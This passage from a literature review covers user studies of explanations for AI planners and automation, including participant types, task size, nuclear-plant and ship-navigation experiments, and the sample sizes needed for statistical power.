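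| Eifler and colleagues | Choose goals for a plan | Any set of goals, 30 minutes | Recruited online | 100 per task | Bonus for good plans | Yes |
| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | Accept or reject route changes | 2 choices, 18 suggestions | Mostly students | 60 | — | Yes |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | Choose a vehicle | 2 choices, 200 missions | Students | 131 | — | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, 2016 | Decide whether to wear protective gear | 2 choices, 24 buildings | Online workers | 160 | Survival in the game | Yes |
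| Chen, Boggess and Feng | Rate explanations of routes | 3 maps | Online workers | 100 | — | No |
| Krarup and colleagues, 2021 | Compare pairs of plans | Whole plans | Volunteers | 20 | — | No |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Check a web agent's answers | 8 answers | Technology-company employees | 12 | — | Yes |
| He, Demartini and Gadiraju | Edit and supervise an assistant's plans | 6 everyday tasks | Recruited online | 248 | — | Yes |

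Control-room research also relies mostly on non-experts. Of the 17 experimental articles that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used people without expertise in the field and one did not specify who took part. The other four used experts, but two of those counted car drivers as experts. Of the remaining two, one used airline pilots and the other used nuclear operators.

### What a small task changes

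If each of a plan's $L$ steps allows $b$ actions, there are $b^L$ possible sequences, or a billion for nine steps with ten actions each. The tank game had only four targets, so students could often work out the answer unaided, and an explanation could add little.

Gyevnar and Towers make the same criticism of next-action tests in general. They add that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a user would have to read hundreds of explanations to follow one task. For long tasks, they propose asking about the agent's goal instead. Researchers train several agents on different rewards, and participants say which goal each agent is pursuing. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) used this test, and participants were right only 53 percent of the time even with the best explanation it tested.

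Plan length also affects how people can use a fully detailed explanation. In the robot-steering experiment, the most detailed version had eight instructions, and people could follow all of them. Someone given a trace of a thousand actions has to choose what to read. If full detail works better than a summary for eight steps, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would for a thousand.

Frequent errors also make people's rejections look more reliable than they would be in real use. In the 2024 Australian experiment, where a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, students with the more detailed display rejected 73 percent of the wrong ones and about 9 percent of the good ones, so roughly three out of four rejections were justified. If the same students judged 100,000 recommendations of which only 100 were wrong, they would reject 73 of the wrong ones but also about 9,060 good ones,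 and fewer than one rejection in a hundred would be justified. Real operators would soon reject fewer recommendations, and would then miss more of the wrong ones. In some experiments, such as the test of the after-action review, participants were also told to expect errors.

In all of these tasks, a mistake meant losing only some points, part of a bonus or a simulated life, while reading a long explanation took effort. Online workers may also hurry. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* began with questions to check that people understood the survey, but it still recommends adding attention checks to catch those who rush. Several of its participants also said the task or the explanations confused them. Low stakes could make detail look less useful than it is, because people skip it. Higher stakes might not reverse this, since emergencies leave less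 time to read.

Most participants used a new kind of explanation in only one session. In one experiment, the detailed display clearly helped the Australian students only after about 100 missions, and most studies include far fewer.

More time does not always help, though. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked with a robot for five weeks. The robot patrolled patients' rooms in a rehabilitation unit and alerted staff on their phones if, for instance, someone was lying on the floor. The staff repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice questions about the robot, such as what it does after it finds a closed door, and rated their confidence in their answers.

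On topics where they lacked information, the staff grew more confident with experience, but their answers did not improve. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot gave them too little feedback to correct their mistaken beliefs, whereas the Australian students got feedback after every mission. The hospital study did not compare explanations, so it is unknown whether more detailed ones would have brought the staff's confidence into line with their accuracy.

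### Why researchers still use small tasks and novices

A small task, such as choosing between two vehicles, has one right answer that the experimenter knows, unlike a search for the price of an aquarium pass. Small tasks also let the experimenter change one thing and hold the rest constant, as Edmonds and colleagues did when they added force readings to a display of a robot's actions.

Small tasks are quick, so each person can do many of them. The students in the 2024 Australian experiment each judged about 50 wrong recommendations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, the first of the base-defense experiments, the agent was wrong three times in each block of eight missions, so a participant's rate of correct rejections in a block could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. For someone whose true rate is 73 percent, the typical measurement error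 is about 6 percentage points with 50 cases and 26 points with three.

The best argument for using novices as study participants comes from the nuclear industry, where trained operators are scarce. *Novices as models of expert operators* reviews three experiments in which university students did simplified control-room tasks on a simplified interface. These tasks were about as mentally demanding for the students as the original tasks were for expert operators. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which launched this work, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator.

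This supports using students to find out which tasks overload people, but it does not show that students and operators would benefit from the same explanation, because what people gain depends on what they already know. An experienced driver at the depot might know the bridge's weight limit and catch the error from the abstract plan alone, while a newcomer would need both numbers and a hint to compare them. Novices are also the right people to test if they are the intended users, as with a household robot.

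### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a simulator of an entire nuclear plant. In the first two, the automation worked on individual parts of the plant and included controllers, automatic programs, and interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. The more transparent displays showed what the automation was doing next to the component concerned.

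According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with these displays responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, operators also rated their awareness of the situation higher when spoken messages identified both the failed equipment and the cause than when the messages identified only the equipment or when there were no messages. Reasons seem to matter to professionals too, although this measure was a self-rating.

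In the third experiment, an agent took over the procedure for starting up a cold plant, and the crew supervised it. Some crews had separate displays that showed the agent's past and current actions, its place in the start-up sequence, and any alerts. These displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or how well crews achieved their goals. Crews that had them also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often.

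This third experiment most resembles supervising a planner, because a program worked through a long sequence of actions. Skraaning and Jamieson themselves advise caution in applying the transparency principle to agents. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention from the plant.

But the third experiment used a different kind of automation from the others and showed the information in a different place, so the separate screens, rather than the detail, may have caused the harm. Showing the agent's next action beside the valve or pump it was about to operate would test this.

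Many military experiments use a three-level transparency model. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found mixed support for its predictions about performance, workload and trust, and considered it premature to call the model validated. They also found that even the laboratory that developed the model applied its levels inconsistently, so a result for "level 2" in one experiment may not apply to "level 2" in another.

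### Ship navigators and a collision-avoidance system

The most direct test of detail with professionals is *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), in which 34 navigators interpreted information from a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and shallow water. The study used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which varied how much the screen showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The researchers had designed the display for navigators. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, they observed and interviewed 11 navigators, then developed the design in workshops with five.

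With more transparency, the navigators had better situation awareness and no increase in workload. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic generally reduced their awareness, increased their workload and slowed them down at every level of transparency, but they still understood the system's reasoning well if the display was transparent enough.

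Professionals can thus benefit from a detailed display that suits their work, but they take longer when using it, as people did in the base-defense experiment by Stowers and colleagues. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn against applying the result to time-critical tasks. The navigators' task was to interpret the system's information, so the experiment does not show whether they would have stopped a dangerous maneuver.

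### What motion-planning experts want explained

People who build planners may need a different kind of detail from people who supervise them. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues surveyed 29 experts in motion planning, which means computing how a robot should move its body and joints between positions without hitting anything. Almost all worked or studied at universities, and their median experience was four years.

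The experts wanted to know why a planner had failed, why it had chosen one movement over another, why it had taken so long, and why it had not found a better solution. They also criticized sample explanations. According to one sample, a robot had taken an unexpected path around a table because the planner had too little computing time to find a better one. Three experts objected that this did not explain why the better path was hard to find. According to another sample, a robot could not reach its target because the limits on speed, target position and collisions conflicted. Three experts wanted to know why they conflicted, and one wanted something simpler, such as how far the target was beyond the arm's reach.

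Most of these requests were for deeper causes rather than more steps. Seven of the 29 also asked for explanations of what to change, similar to what helped people in the shelf-filling experiment. Two experts worried about how much to reveal, because many combinations of constraints can make a problem unsolvable. One thought an explanation based on the cost of the two paths would help a new user but be trivial to an expert.

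Most of the experts had debugging in mind, but Brandão and colleagues did not test whether any of these explanations helped the experts fix a planner. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) allows a comparison with laypeople. It contains 1,893 questions that 100 online participants wanted robots to be able to answer, and only four of the participants had ever programmed a robot.

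### How many people an experiment needs

The power of an experiment is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Suppose they compare two groups, use the conventional 5 percent threshold for significance, and want to detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations between the averages. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

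$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power of 80 percent. For a medium difference ($d = 0.5$), the formula gives 63 people per group, and a small correction for estimating the spread from the data raises this to 64. The experiment needs 128 people across its two groups. The next table applies the exact calculation to other group sizes.

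| People per group | Roughly the size of | Chance of detecting $d = 0.5$ | Smallest $d$ detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The route-drawing experiment (Hurley and colleagues) | 26% | 1.06 |
| 30 | The StarCraft II and bottle experiments | 48% | 0.74 |
| 36 | The teamwork study (Silva and colleagues) | 55% | 0.67 |
| 50 | Each task in the goal-conflict study (Eifler and colleagues) | 70% | 0.57 |
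| 64 | The 2024 Australian experiment | 80% | 0.50 |

Studies can reasonably aim to detect a medium difference. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that more transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed. Differences of this size are fairly easy to detect. But published averages tend to be too high if small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, and the effects on some measures are smaller. In the Australian experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, more detail lowered workload by about 0.3 standard deviations, a difference that takes about 175 people per group to detect.

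The null results from the experiments in the first three rows of the table therefore don't show whether medium-sized differences exist. These results concern route drawing, abstract versus detailed causal explanations, force readings, and the type of explanation in the teamwork study. Zhou's null result on matching detail to skill is even weaker evidence, because testing whether an effect differs between two groups takes about four times as many people as testing for an overall effect of the same size, and Zhou's study had 42 participants.

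If each person is tested under both conditions and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, a study needs 34 people to detect a medium difference, instead of 128. With 12 people, as in the study of the web agent's checklist, the chance of detecting it is still only about one in three. Small samples also weaken the frequent finding that detail adds no workload. Even if all 34 navigators had worked with every display, detecting a workload change of 0.3 standard deviations would have taken about 90 people, again assuming a correlation of 0.5.

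Two null results are more convincing. Across six experiments combined, detail did not help the Australian students reject more wrong recommendations, and each student saw many such recommendations. He, Demartini and Gadiraju compared about 124 people who could edit an assistant's plans with about as many who could not. Editing did not clearly improve people's final results, although the study had a more than 95 percent chance of detecting a medium difference.

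Significant results from small groups also exaggerate the true effect. With 15 people per group, a difference is significant only if it is at least 0.75 standard deviations in the sample. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant estimate will be at least 1.5 times the true difference. The large gaps in the shelf-filling experiment, where some groups had 11 people, may well shrink in a larger study.

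### How often researchers test people at all

Most published work on explainable AI involves no test with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 253 that used terms such as "user experiments". Of these, 128 (0.7 percent of all the papers searched) had evaluated something with people. This is probably an underestimate, because the search would have missed papers that described their studies in other words.

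*Position* (2026) used a language model to survey the literature and found a much higher figure, 11 percent. It left out research on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. By contrast, 56 percent of the papers claimed to measure faithfulness (how well an explanation matches what the model really does), which does not guarantee that the explanation helps the reader.

Both counts cover explainable AI in general. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) reviewed 22 robotics papers that proposed ways to generate explanations. Eighteen had tested their methods only in simulation, and 11 proposed a way to evaluate the explanations, though not necessarily with people. The share proposing an evaluation is probably lower in the field as a whole, because the review excluded papers that scored poorly on a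 ten-question quality checklist, and one question was whether the paper evaluated its explanations. None of the three reviews counts studies of planners separately. The nearest figure is Siu and colleagues' count of untested claims about temporal logic.
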